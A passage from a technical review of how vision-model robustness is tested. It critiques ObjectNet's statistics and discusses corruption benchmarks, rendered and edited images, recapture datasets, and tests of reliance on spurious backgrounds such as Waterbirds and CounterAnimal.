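Barbu and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that they did. First, they made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet, retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its photographs and testing the model on others.

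| ObjectNet photographs per class used for retraining | Top-1 accuracy, 113 shared classes (%) | Top-1 accuracy, all 313 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | – |
| 8 | 39 | 23 |
| 16 | 45 | 28 |
| 64 | 50 | 31 |

Eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on 11 other datasets, but by only 10 points on this one. The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes from the controls rather than from peculiarities of the pictures.

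That comparison is weaker than it looks, because on the other datasets the model had to learn the classes from the first few images, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the 113-class test, ResNet-152 had already learned the classes from ImageNet. Retraining the last layer also can only recombine features that the network already computes. The gain will be small if those features work poorly on odd poses, but also if they work poorly on blurred or badly lit images.

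With 64 photographs per class, the model regained 21 of the 40 to 45 points it had lost. Some of that gain may be unrelated to pose. If the new layer chose among 113 classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000, it had fewer wrong answers to choose from.

### Did background, pose and viewpoint cause it?

The second piece of evidence is a breakdown of ResNet-152's accuracy by condition. Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms from best to worst within each class, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. The averages for the best and worst rooms differed by 15 points. The same procedure gave a difference of 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for rotation.

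Ranking before averaging produces a spread even when the conditions make no difference. If you roll four ordinary dice many times and sort each roll, the highest die averages 5.2 and the lowest 1.8, even though the dice are identical.

How large would the spread be for ObjectNet's rooms? The arithmetic here and in the next few paragraphs is not from the original paper. With about 160 photographs per class, each room has about 40. At an accuracy of 29%, sampling error gives the accuracy in one room a standard deviation of

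$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{40}} \approx 7.2 \text{ points}$$

The largest and smallest of four independent normal values lie 2.06 standard deviations apart on average, so chance alone would separate the best and worst rooms by about 15 points. This estimate is slightly too high because it assumes that every class has the same accuracy. Classes such as plungers scored 60–80% and classes such as plates scored under 5%, and sampling error is smaller when accuracy is closer to 0% or 100%. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap expected from chance is about 13 points.

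The published spread for rooms is thus close to what one would expect if the room made no difference. For the three viewpoints, chance alone would produce a spread of 9 to 10 points, so the published spread of 15 points probably includes a real effect of viewpoint.

Rotation is harder to assess because each class has only about three photographs for each of the 50 rotations. Within a class, chance alone would separate accuracy on the best and worst rotations by far more than 20 points. The published figure is presumably based on coarser groups or excludes the extremes. Barbu and colleagues caution that the lower-ranked rotations have few images per class.

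They add that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet's level if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. A NeurIPS reviewer found this crucial because it seemed to rule out explanations such as lighting. But if one chooses and measures the conditions on the same photographs, their high accuracy will be partly luck. Picking the best of the 12 combinations of room and viewpoint in each class, with about 13 photographs per combination, would raise accuracy by 17 to 20 points even if neither factor mattered.

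To check whether differences between rooms are due to chance, an analyst can rank the rooms on half of each class's photographs and measure accuracy on the other half. If the ranking is purely accidental, the difference in accuracy between high-ranked and low-ranked rooms will average zero. The analyst could instead shuffle the room labels within each class many times and repeat the original analysis each time, which shows how large a spread chance produces.

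Avoiding ranking would be better still. If each room keeps its label across classes, it has about 4,600 photographs from the shared classes, and chance would separate the best and worst rooms by only about 1.4 points. But averaging over classes could hide opposite effects, since a kitchen might make plates easier to recognize and pillows harder. The controls were meant to break that link between an object and its usual place. An analyst should therefore choose the usual room for each class in advance, for example by asking people who have not seen the scores, and compare accuracy there with accuracy elsewhere. If a quarter of the photographs come from the usual room, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.5 points.

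A logistic regression can estimate these effects together:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha_{\text{class}} + \beta_{\text{room}} + \gamma_{\text{viewpoint}} + \delta_{\text{rotation}} + \theta u + w_{\text{worker}}$$

Here *u* is 1 if the object is in its usual room and 0 otherwise, so *θ* measures how much the usual room helps. The last term is there because each worker submitted 16 photographs on average, all taken with the same phone in the same home.

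Estimating interactions, where one condition changes the effect of another, takes more data. A tipped-over chair, for instance, might be difficult to recognize only from above. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, and an average class has photographs of fewer than 160 of them. Even with perfectly random assignment, about 460 combinations would be empty and only 18 would have two or more photographs, so interactions can't be estimated within a class. An analyst could still estimate how room and viewpoint interact on average by pooling the 113 classes, which gives about 1,500 photographs for each combination of room and viewpoint.

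### Cropping the photographs to the object

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from other objects in the photographs. If a model answers "table" for a photograph of a banana on a table, the answer is marked wrong because ObjectNet's label is "banana", even though the table is there. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that the original study had used models built to name a single object on scenes that contain several. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the 113 shared classes and ran six models on the boxed regions alone.

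In Borji's own tests, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole photographs. For bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. But his scores on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, perhaps because he prepared the images differently, and the original study's code was not available. Accuracy on the boxes was only 10 to 15 points higher than the published scores, which leaves a gap of 25 to 35 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet. Even if the full 30-point gain were added to the published scores, a gap of at least 15 points would remain, so Borji agreed with the original conclusion that models do much worse on ObjectNet.

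The gain from cropping has more than one possible explanation, because cropping removes other objects that the model might name, removes much of the background, and makes the object larger in the model's input. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, cut out the object along its outline, which raised accuracy further. This fits the idea that surroundings mislead the models, but it doesn't show whether the type of room or the clutter is responsible. Barbu and colleagues assigned the room but gave no instructions about where in it to put the object or how tidy the spot should be.

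The size of the remaining gap is also uncertain, because Borji compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with whole ImageNet ones, and cropping might have raised the ImageNet scores too. ImageNet's validation images have bounding boxes, so researchers can crop both sets, as Mayo and colleagues later did in their experiment with people.

While drawing the boxes, Borji found some wrong labels, some objects he thought people could hardly recognise, and many objects partly hidden by a hand. Some classes are also easy to confuse, such as envelopes and letters, or padlocks and combination locks. Errors on such pictures are weak evidence of how well a model handles background or pose.

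If scenes with several objects are the problem, one could use an object detector, which finds and names every object in a picture. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 matching classes. Average precision fell from 51.2 to 23.9 for one and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. These drops probably overstate the failure, because each photograph has a box for only one object and a detector may lose points for correctly finding a second.

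### Randomizing, balancing and crossing

Random assignment, which ObjectNet uses, is one of three common ways to control a nuisance factor. Dataset builders can also balance a factor by setting quotas so that each condition appears equally often, or cross several factors by photographing every combination of their conditions.

Fixed studio equipment makes it practical to photograph objects under every combination of conditions. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) photographed model cars, boats and other small-scale objects on a turntable under an arch of 11 cameras. Combining the cameras with eight rotations, five lighting conditions and three focus settings gave 1,320 images of each object on each background. *CURE-OR* (2018) used several devices to photograph 100 household-sized objects in five orientations and against five backgrounds. The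 backgrounds were three studio backdrops, a real living room and a real office.

In a crossed design, the same objects appear under every condition. If accuracy is lower in the office than against a white backdrop, harder objects cannot be the reason. The follow-up study *Object Recognition under Multifarious Conditions* (2019) could therefore compare backgrounds, devices and orientations one at a time. Because every combination of conditions has photographs, researchers can also measure how the conditions interact.

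The cost rises with every added factor. Covering all 600 combinations of background, pose and viewpoint once for each of ObjectNet's 313 classes would take 187,800 usable photographs. At ObjectNet's wages and rejection rate, that would cost about $90,000, nearly four times the wages paid for the original collection.

Crossed datasets tend to save money by using few objects, which limits what they show about a class. Suppose a builder photographs *m* objects from a class *k* times each. If accuracy varies between objects with variance σ²ₒ, and between photographs of one object with variance σ²ₚ, the variance of the estimated accuracy for the class is

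$$\frac{\sigma_o^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{mk}$$

Taking more photographs of the same objects reduces only the second term. *Are These the Same Apple?* (2023) describes a dataset with 96 studio images of each object, from 24 poses under four kinds of lighting. Its ten largest categories have ten objects each, or 960 images per category. If a model's average accuracy is 29%, and its accuracy on individual objects has a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for one of these categories is about 8 points. With 160 photographs of 160 different objects, it would be 3.6 points. For estimating accuracy on a class, photographing many objects in many homes, as ObjectNet does, is therefore better than photographing a few objects from many angles on a turntable. The turntable is better for learning how one object's appearance changes as it rotates. The dataset also has four photographs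 of each object in ordinary surroundings, which can be used to check whether results from the studio hold outside it.

Balancing suits field work, where a team can't arrange every combination of conditions but can count the photographs taken under each condition. For example, more than 20 collectors in four cities took photographs with three models of smart glasses for *SUPERGLASSES* (2026), a benchmark for assistants in smart glasses. They followed a shared list that balanced lighting, camera angle and type of object.

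Factors can be correlated even when each condition has the same number of photographs. A collector who must take half the photographs at night and half from above could take all the night photographs from above. Nobody could then tell whether darkness or the angle caused the errors. Quotas for pairs of conditions prevent this. Random assignment makes such a complete overlap unlikely in a large sample, but a class with 160 photographs will still be somewhat uneven.

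A dataset of about ObjectNet's size can combine these methods. A builder could request 150 photographs per class, one for each pairing of the 50 rotations with the three viewpoints, and spread the four rooms evenly across them. Shifting the room assignments from one class to the next would cover all 600 combinations of rotation, viewpoint and room, with about 78 photographs of each across 313 classes. Workers would fail at some requests more often than others, so the app would have to resend each failed request until someone completed it.

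## Can rendered or altered images isolate one cause of failure?

In ObjectNet, the chairs photographed from above are not the same chairs as those photographed from the side, and they stand in other people's homes. A researcher who alters one property of an image and leaves the rest alone can compare each image with itself. If *c* is the alteration, such as adding fog or turning the object over, its effect on a classifier's accuracy is

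$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[f(c(x_i))=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]\Big)$$

As in a crossed design, harder objects can't explain the difference. An ordinary classifier also always gives the same answer for the same image, so if the answer changes, the alteration must have caused the change.

Altering an image may change more than the researcher intended. A program that replaces the background may leave a faint halo around the object, and the classifier may be reacting to the halo. Researchers alter images in four main ways: digital corruption, 3D rendering, editing with generative models, and rephotographing pictures under controlled conditions. Each method can change different properties and has different side effects.

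### Comparing answers image by image

Suppose a classifier sees 100 images before and after an alteration.

| | Correct after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy falls by only five points, although 15 answers changed from right to wrong or back. To judge whether the alteration would also lower accuracy on other images of this kind, one can use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and looks only at those 15. If the alteration were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, each of the 15 would be like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 is

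$$2\sum_{k=10}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^{15} \approx 0.30$$

so the test finds no clear difference. That doesn't mean the alteration is harmless. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, the split would be 100 to 50, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the five-point drop is 3.8 points here, but it would be 5.9 points if the altered images came from a separate sample of 100.

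The test requires more than the two accuracies. On 100 images, a drop from 80% to 75% could mean that anywhere from 5 to 25 correct answers became wrong. If 5 became wrong and none became right, the p-value would be 0.06, but if 25 became wrong and 20 became right, it would be 0.55. Anyone publishing such a comparison should therefore release the model's answer for every image.

Some changes in a model's output don't affect its accuracy. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate wrong answers that stay the same from those that change to another wrong class. They also track confidence, because a system that accepts only confident answers may reject an image that it still classifies correctly.

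### Digital corruptions

The simplest alterations are filters applied to a finished photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 of them to ImageNet's validation images to make the ImageNet-C test set. The filters include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

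Some corruptions are much more damaging than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. Let *E* be the top-1 error rate of model *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on clean images:

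$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

A model can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. AlexNet's error on clean images is 43.5% and ResNet-50's is 23.9%. Suppose that fog raises them to 80% and 62% on average. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 62/80, or 78%. But fog added 38.1 points to its error and only 36.5 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 38.1/36.5, or 104%. ResNet-50's published averages are close to the results of this invented example.

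| Model | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the apparent improvement came from higher overall accuracy. The later networks in the table did improve on both measures. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones.

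ImageNet-C holds the object and the scene fixed almost perfectly. One minor flaw is that the images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed. The larger weakness is the choice of corruptions. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations. A companion set, ImageNet-P, includes small shifts and rotations, in sequences of more than 30 frames that each differ slightly from the last. When the scale of the picture changed gradually, ResNet-18's top prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time.

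The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although fog affects a car's camera far more often than frosted glass does. And the score measures general robustness only if the corruptions are new to the model. In earlier experiments, training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types, so a model trained on ImageNet-C's own filters could score well without being robust in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage such training and supply four extra corruptions for tuning. Web training data may include many of the 15 anyway, so the later LAION-C uses more unusual distortions.

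### Rendering 3D objects

A graphics program can draw a 3D model of a chair from any side, at any size and in front of any background, whereas a filter cannot show the back of a chair in a photograph taken from the front. Rendering also makes it quick to produce crossed designs, which include every combination of the factors being tested. *PUG* (2023), from researchers at Meta and the Mila institute, describes a set of 215,040 images that crosses 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera orientations. Rendering the set took about an hour on 64 graphics processors, while ObjectNet's photographs took a year to collect.

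*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for such experiments. A user supplies 3D objects and surroundings, lists the properties to vary, and chooses how to search the combinations. The program renders each scene, runs the model on it and logs the prediction. The researchers tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. Covering the objects in animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, cut accuracy by 90–95% on images the network had previously classified correctly, and its new predictions usually matched the skin better than the shape.

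Leclerc and colleagues also rendered a coffee mug in 408 settings. The network did best in front of skies, fields and mountains and worst in indoor and city scenes. If it had relied mainly on a mug's usual surroundings, it should have done better indoors. Accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges, so they suggest that clutter was the problem. Researchers could not separate the effects of clutter and unusual surroundings using ObjectNet's photographs.

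All of this depends on one 3D model of a mug, and a single 3D model can represent its class poorly. Even with the mug in an easy pose on a white background, the network recognised it in only 13.4% of renderings, compared with 42.0% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. For the bowl, the figures were 17.5% and 84.0%, but the network recognised the rendered lemon every time.

To find out whether failures on renderings also occur in photographs, Leclerc and colleagues set up a real room to match one of their virtual ones. For each object, they picked five scenes the network had classified correctly and five it had got wrong, recreated them by hand and photographed them. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases. Because half of the chosen renderings were failures, unrelated results would have agreed 50% of the time, however well the network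 did on the photographs. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, perhaps because reflections are hard to render. The check covered only one network and one room.

PUG: ImageNet, a second dataset in *PUG*, has 88,328 images of objects from 151 ImageNet classes. The images vary one factor at a time: camera angle, pose, size, texture, lighting or background.

| Model | ImageNet photographs (%) | Varied size (%) | Varied background (%) | Varied lighting (%) |
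|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| ViT-Base (ImageNet-21k) | 84.3 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

ResNet-50's 52-point drop in the first row includes whatever accuracy the model loses on rendered objects in general, as well as any effect of the background, because the left-hand column comes from photographs. Isolating the effect of the background requires comparing renderings with renderings, for example the same object in its default setting and in each of the others. Comparisons between models are safer, and the ranking does change from column to column. *PUG* reports no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and robustness to these factors. But with the 11 models it lists, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate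 one.

Rendering can also show which part of a question a model fails on. Another *PUG* dataset tests models that match images with captions, first on the background, then on which animal is present, then on where it is. Most of the ten models, all from 2023 or earlier, recognised the background. Given two captions that differed only in whether a single animal was on the left or the right, they chose correctly between 46.7% and 52.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

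### Objects in unusual poses

Rendering helps most with pose, because people rarely photograph objects from unusual angles, such as a television from behind. In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) rendered about 47,000 3D objects in some 1,200 categories, each from 12 random orientations on a plain background. The best CLIP-type model classified 32.9% of the images correctly and recognised 52.1% of the objects from at least one of their 12 orientations. Deitke and colleagues use the second figure to represent accuracy on objects in their usual pose, and they interpret the gap as a dramatic loss of accuracy from unusual orientations.

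As with the ranking of ObjectNet's rooms, taking the best of 12 attempts produces a gap even if orientation doesn't matter. A model with a 10% chance of getting each image right, regardless of orientation, would recognise 72% of objects at least once. The published figures imply that when the tested model recognised an object, it did so from 7.6 of the 12 orientations on average. A fairer test would compare each object's upright view with the others.

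In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects both upright and rotated, without a background, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. Flickering noise followed each image to interrupt further processing. Both groups then repeated the task with no time limit.

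| | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image-only networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The networks scored nearly perfectly on upright objects, so the drop is due to rotation rather than an inability to handle renderings. But the size of the drop also reflects how Ollikka and colleagues chose the images. They tested EfficientNet, a network that had done well on such poses, on 180 random rotations of each object, then picked one that it classified correctly and, where possible, one that it misclassified. So 45 of the 96 rotated images were included because EfficientNet had misclassified them. The wrong name offered to people and models was also usually EfficientNet's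 incorrect answer or its second-ranked answer.

Networks tend to make the same mistakes, so this selection lowers their scores. The five networks averaged 54.2% on the images that EfficientNet had misclassified and 80.0% on the others, while people given enough time were nearly perfect on both. An earlier study had found that EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random poses. If the images it misclassified made up that share of the test, the networks' average would be about 76% instead of 67%. People would still do far better than the networks, but not far better than Gemini. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether Gemini did so well because it can reconsider an image given the two names or because it had different training data.

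When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the networks, but people and networks failed on different images. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of the stretcher's legs. People were more often unsure about a jellyfish with the outline of a lampshade.

### Editing photographs with diffusion models

A rendered object never looks quite like a photograph. The alternative is to change only part of a real photograph. Some tests of background reliance cut an object out and paste it onto a new background, which leaves visible edges. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid such edges with a diffusion model, a network that makes pictures by removing noise step by step.

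To change a background, their program adds noise to the photograph, then uses the diffusion model to remove it over 50 steps. At each step it puts the original object back with a matching amount of noise, so that the object stays the same while its edges blend into the new surroundings. The program can also make the background more or less finely detailed. To change an object's size, position or angle, it removes the object and fills in the hole, then resizes, moves or rotates the object and blends it back in. Applying 11 such edits to 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals produced 47,872 images.

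Making the background busier lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 9.23%. Li and colleagues argue that this drop is easier to interpret than ObjectNet's, which has several possible causes. The 3DB experiments with the mug, which used a different technique, also found that busy backgrounds lower accuracy.

The edits still leave traces. Li and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) to measure how far their resized images were from real ones. Their method scored 32.59 and simple pasting scored 50.64, so blending helped, but it did not make the edited set indistinguishable from photographs. Researchers can measure the damage by running the whole procedure without changing the attribute, removing the object and putting it back at the same size and place. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the editing. A busy generated background could also contain something that looks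 like another class, in which case an error would resemble ObjectNet's banana on a table. Rotating a flat cut-out can tilt a dog but can't show it from behind.

ImageNet-D (2024) generates whole pictures from text, pairing an object with an unusual background, texture or material, and keeps those that several existing models misclassified. This method can produce scenes that nobody has photographed, but the object also changes from picture to picture, so the comparison is no longer between an image and its altered copy. *PUG* adds that image generators often fail to follow part of the prompt. Someone therefore has to check that each picture matches its prompt.

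### Photographing pictures again

Software can only approximate how dim light affects a camera sensor, so ImageNet-ES and its successor, ES Diverse, were made by photographing existing pictures with real cameras. For ImageNet-ES, the pictures were displayed on a screen and photographed under 54 conditions. For ES Diverse, they were printed and photographed under 162. Both datasets start from the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 200 classes, so researchers can compare versions of the same photograph across all the conditions.

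When an image is recaptured by photographing it on a screen or in print, the screen or paper also alters it. Even under good light, a photograph of a print differs from the original file in colour and sharpness. Comparing two photographs of the same print taken at different camera settings therefore shows the effect of the setting more clearly than comparing one photograph with the file. Because the picture is flat, recapture can test the effects of the camera and lighting but not the object's pose.

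Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017), in *Are we done with object recognition?*, had a person hold 200 household objects in front of a humanoid robot and change mainly one thing at a time. The person turned the object to show its other sides in one sequence, moved it closer and farther away in another, and carried it around the robot in another so that the background changed. A person can't keep distance and angle exactly constant by hand, so the control is looser than in a rendering, but the images come from the cameras that the robot would use.

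### Can corrupted images predict physical failures?

Wei and colleagues tested whether digital corruptions could help someone choose which pictures to photograph. They used 44 classifiers and 500 of the ImageNet-ES photographs. For each classifier, they kept only the photographs it classified correctly in their original form. They made 18 corrupted copies of each photograph, using nine corruptions at two severities, and averaged the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class across these copies. They treated photographs with a low average as risky, then checked how many of the failures on recaptured pictures came from the riskiest 20% of photographs.

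| How the 20% were chosen | Failures found, mild screen conditions (%) | Failures found, mild print conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability on 18 corrupted copies | 67 | 45 |
| Low probability on 18 copies with changed geometry or brightness | 60 | 37 |
| Low confidence on the original | 58 | 36 |
| At random (expected) | 20 | 20 |

Confidence on the original photograph provides most of the ability to predict failure, and the corrupted copies add about nine points. The gain depends on using each photograph's own score. When Wei and colleagues gave each photograph the score of another photograph of the same class, the probability that a failure ranked as riskier than a success fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, where 0.5 is chance.

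The method stopped working on the harshest prints, where average accuracy was under 20% and the same probability was 0.51. A ranking is also of little use there, because if 90% of pictures fail, even the best possible selection of 20% of the pictures contains only 22% of the failures. Wei and colleagues first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it, although the gain over clean confidence held up when they swapped the halves of the data. People have not yet checked whether the objects in the recaptured pictures are still recognisable.

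Identifying fragile images is easier than predicting how robust a model will be. When Wei and colleagues tried to predict each model's performance under mild physical conditions, tracking individual images helped for some targets but not others. The corrupted and recaptured images also share their content and differ mainly in noise, blur, contrast and light, whereas natural shifts involve new objects and places. Taori and colleagues (2020) compared 204 models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted little about robustness to natural ones. The 85% agreement in 3DB is consistent with this finding because its photographs reproduced the renderings as closely as possible.

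An altered image can only reveal a cause that someone thought to vary. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that their network did worse on a coffee mug when its inside was visible, and remembered that ImageNet's mugs usually contain coffee. They wrote a new control that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. At only 20.7% of viewpoints did the network give the same answer for every mixture, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. The usual controls for background, pose, size and lighting would not have uncovered this.

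## How can a test show that a model relies on the wrong cue?

If every mug in a test set contains coffee, a model that recognises coffee gets the same score as one that recognises mugs. A shortcut like this lowers accuracy only on images where the cue and the labelled object don't appear together, such as an empty mug or a bowl of coffee. Leclerc and colleagues rendered their images, so they could make such exceptions at will. Researchers who use photographs have to find or build them, then score them separately because errors on rare images barely lower the average.

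### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues introduced the best-known test of this kind, Waterbirds, in 2020. Its pictures show birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the model has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land. Bird type and background together divide the pictures into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group *g* the model does worst:

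$$A_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g}\; P\,[f(x)=y \mid g]$$

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP model in each group. The last column is for a hypothetical mix in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time.

| Group | CLIP's accuracy (%) | Share of images in the invented mix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 88.3 | 47.5 |
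| Waterbird on land | 70.1 | 2.5 |
| Landbird on water | 90.5 | 2.5 |
| Landbird on land | 99.1 | 47.5 |

With this mix, CLIP's average accuracy is 93.0%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, is 70.1%. The average alone doesn't show how often the model fails on that group.

On water backgrounds, CLIP classifies 88.3% of waterbirds and 9.5% of landbirds as waterbirds. On land backgrounds, the figures are 70.1% and 0.9%. A water background therefore makes CLIP more likely to choose "waterbird" for both kinds of bird. Both this effect and a general bias towards "landbird" lower CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds on land, its worst group. Correcting the general bias could raise worst-group accuracy without making CLIP less sensitive to the background, so it is safer to publish all four accuracies than only the lowest.

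The lowest measured accuracy also tends to underestimate the true minimum when there are many small groups, because chance alone spreads the measurements, as it did in the ranking of ObjectNet's rooms. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 50 groups, and each group has 25 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 61%.

### Swapping the background

Waterbirds has two classes and one planted cue. Xiao and colleagues (2020) wanted to know how much models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs depend on backgrounds, and built ImageNet-9 to find out. They merged many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one version of the test set, the new background comes from a picture of the same class. In another, it comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class.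 The difference in accuracy is the background gap:

$$G = A_{\text{same class}} - A_{\text{random class}}$$

Any accuracy lost to cutting and pasting affects both terms of *G*, so most of it cancels out. Other versions remove the object, so any accuracy above chance must come from the background or the outline of the hole.

### CounterAnimal, built from one model's errors

A background that misleads an ImageNet-trained model may not mislead a web-trained one. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set of real photographs built to find backgrounds that mislead web-trained models. The researchers downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed pictures that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or in which the animal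 was mostly hidden, and labelled the backgrounds by hand using 14 categories such as snow, grass and sky.

Next they ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept only the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they labelled the photographs with the background where the model was most accurate "easy" and those with the background where it was least accurate "hard". The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass.

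Wang and colleagues tested 21 CLIP-type models, and all of them did worse on the hard group, by between 9.4 and 30.2 points.

| Network, from smaller to larger | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
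| ViT-L/14 | DataComp1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Larger networks lost less accuracy, as did networks trained on carefully filtered data. More data of the same kind helped little. For ViT-L/14, moving from LAION's 400 million image-text pairs to its two billion cut the drop from 17.6 to 16.0 points.

The largest drop occurs in the model whose results were used to choose the backgrounds, and some of that drop is due to chance. An average animal has about 160 easy and 130 hard photographs. At 70% accuracy, sampling error alone gives the difference in accuracy between groups of that size a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, so some animals will have passed the five-point threshold by chance. Chance can't explain most of a 30-point drop, though, and the other models' results were not used in the selection. Wang and colleagues also left out this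 network design and its training data when they studied the effect of scale.

Choosing test photographs by one model's errors is a bigger problem when comparing different kinds of model. Suppose two models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 photographs, and 100 of those errors are the same. On the 200 photographs that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they are equally accurate overall. ImageNet-A has this bias in full because it keeps only photographs that a chosen network got wrong. CounterAnimal is less biased because Wang and colleagues kept whole groups of photographs with the same background, including many that their CLIP model got right.

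Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained models lost less accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds than CLIP-type models did. They acknowledge that the construction is biased towards CLIP, and argue that earlier test sets, designed around ImageNet models, had the opposite bias. CounterAnimal shows that web-trained models have systematic weaknesses that those earlier tests missed, but it cannot show that ImageNet-trained models depend less on backgrounds in general, because nobody looked for the backgrounds on which those models do worst. A fair comparison would need a second set built the same way from an ImageNet-trained model's errors, or a rule for choosing backgrounds that uses no model, such as how often each animal appears in each setting.

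*From What to How* (2025) found the opposite ranking when it tested how well models separate pictures of a class from distractors that contain only something associated with it. CLIP was more robust to these associations than linear classifiers. CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained misleading text.

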